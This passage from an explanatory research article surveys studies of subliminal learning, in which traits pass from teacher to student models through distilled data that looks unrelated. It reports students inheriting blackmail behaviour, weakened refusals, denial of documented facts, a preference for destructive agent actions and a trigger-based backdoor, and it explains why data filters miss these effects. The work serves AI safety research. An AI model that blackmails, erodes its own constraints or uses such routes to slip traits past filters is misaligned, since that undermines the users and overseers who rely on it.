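*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment. A system prompt told each teacher to love a particular animal, actor or politician. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered number lists from its teacher, and a control student trained on lists from the same model without the prompt. The control version of Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, compared with 78% for the student whose teacher had been told to love him. But Qwen became less likely to name some of the animals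 its teachers had been told to love, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

The same experiment also slightly weakened a constraint. Qwen declined to name a favorite politician about 20% to 25% of the time, both before training and after training on its own plain number lists. It declined less often after training on lists from the teachers with a favorite. All the lists came from the same underlying model and none mentioned politics, so the drop came from the teacher's hidden preference. However, declining to pick a politician is a much milder constraint than refusing to help with a weapon.

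Other work shows that the effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied training with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and learns a small addition to them. Qwen's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when training and testing used the same system prompt, but only to 12.9% when the test omitted it. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) adds that models trained on one narrow kind of data may be poor stand-ins for models with ordinary chat training, which uses much more varied data.

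Where the effect does occur, filtering the training data is not a reliable way to prevent it. In *A balloon effect* (2026), researchers banned some of the output that carried a trait. Transfer then stopped growing after 32 training steps, but at step 80 it was still about a quarter of what it reached without the ban. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the trait was a preference for destructive actions. Adding a model-based check removed only 1 of 1,200 training examples, and transfer did not fall.

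### Different starting weights

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Google DeepMind counts this as evidence against subliminal learning, and most earlier results support this view. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the student learns a direction in its activations similar to the one the system prompt produces in the teacher. These directions are partly specific to each model. Steering OLMo along its own direction for a trait made Qwen's number lists for that trait harder for OLMo to predict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that a student can recover the trait from the pattern in the data only if it shares the teacher's starting weights.

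Tang and colleagues have since weakened this argument. They trained student models on number lists from teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, and varied what the student and teacher had in common. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase in preference in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
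|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A teacher can therefore pass traits to a student that doesn't share its starting point, though the effect was usually small in such cases. The largest gain between Pythia models with different weights and data order was 61.1 points. However, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language.

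Fresh data didn't prevent the transfer either. In a second set of experiments, which used on-policy distillation, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Among the smaller models, sharing a starting point with the teacher didn't consistently increase transfer. With this method, the teacher's token probabilities can transmit the trait even when the text contains no sign of it.

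Different starting weights make subliminal learning a less likely explanation for Gemini but don't rule it out. The swap test is further evidence against it. Gemini's responses to the 734 date prompts were enough to produce date doubt when the rest of the data came from Olmo. Those responses were only 7% of the data, so a hidden signal spread evenly through Gemini's text would have had little effect. The date prompts must have taught the trait more directly. It is still unknown what the other 93% passes on when the date prompts are missing, and a weak subliminal effect could be part of it.

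### The same failure in open models

Conmy repeated the experiment with open models, each time pairing a teacher and a student from different families. He used 20,000 prompts from the same kind of Olmo data and trained with LoRA at a high learning rate.

The blackmail result comes closest to testing erosion, because the student already had chat training. Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before training and 25.8% after training on responses by Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed almost every time. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's responses on those prompts with ones from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, cut the rate to 8.7%. This closely matches the Gemini result, with different models. But Gemma's responses produced almost no blackmail in two smaller students, one of which was probably too weak to handle the scenario, so the trait doesn't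 always transfer.

Unlike in the Gemini experiment, negative emotion passed from teacher to student when Qwen3.5-9B-Base trained on responses from Gemma 3 27B, even after Conmy removed every response in which a judge found any negative emotion. The student's average score for negative emotion was 0.68 out of 10 after one filter and 0.63 after a stricter one that removed about twice as many responses. Both scores were low, but well above the score with a Llama teacher. Removing every response that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from calling itself Gemma but left it just as negative, which is further evidence against the idea that a student adopts traits by learning the teacher's name.

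Filtering by topic failed most clearly for censorship. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of documented facts in a test on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen. A small pretrained Llama model denied about 1% before training on Qwen's responses and about 35% afterward, even though Conmy had removed the responses that a classifier flagged as sensitive. The classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 responses. Later work suggests that more general political content may pass on the trait, which would make this another case of a filter missing mild examples.

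### Good traits and a model's own old responses

Training on another model's answers can also pass on good behavior. Conmy added 660 prompts about China to the 20,000. The student's rate of false denials rose to 48% when the answers to these prompts came from Qwen, and fell to about 5% when they came from Gemma 3 27B, which is more honest on these subjects. The prompts were the same and both sets of answers came from other models, so the difference was due to the teacher's honesty.

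Agents can also learn caution from a teacher. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, students of a teacher that preferred reversible actions chose the reversible option in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% before this training. The filter removed only destructive examples, so the students may simply have imitated the teacher's choices. Another teacher learned to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this behavior. This may be because the behavior was selective, or just because the teacher's training was too weak. If selectivity was the reason, refusing only harmful requests might also be harder to pass on than general caution.

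Useful skills can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to ordinary instructions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student from the same base model by 16.8 points, but a student from a different family did not improve. Google DeepMind concludes from its own results that once a teacher has acquired a behavior, for example through RL, later models can learn it more easily by SFT. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list the Gemini reports alongside a project that uses synthetic documents to teach models positive traits.

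When a model learns from its own responses, its faults and its constraints tend to persist together. For a prompt $x$, the average direction in which SFT pushes a model $\pi$ on its own unfiltered samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the pushes cancel at the first update. If a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, its stored responses contain about 95% refusals and 5% harmful answers, and training on them favors neither. The control runs fit this prediction. Qwen declined to name a politician as often after training on its own number lists as before, and in *Beyond Owls* a student trained on the base model's own answers was no better at counting letters. Random errors in a finite sample can still cause drift, as Thinking Machines found.

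The cancellation ends once the model changes. If a developer later fixes a fault, responses stored before the fix still contain it, and training on them could bring it back. They would also reflect any constraint the model has since lost, which is why self-written refusals can serve as safety data. The results for Gemini and the open models suggest that deleting the visible faults may not be enough. In those experiments, having a model without the fault answer the relevant prompts again worked more reliably, but it is hard to know which prompts are relevant. Conmy notes that the link between role-play and blackmail was not obvious beforehand, and that the Gemini researchers found it only after noticing the large effect of one part of the data, which contained a lot of role-play.
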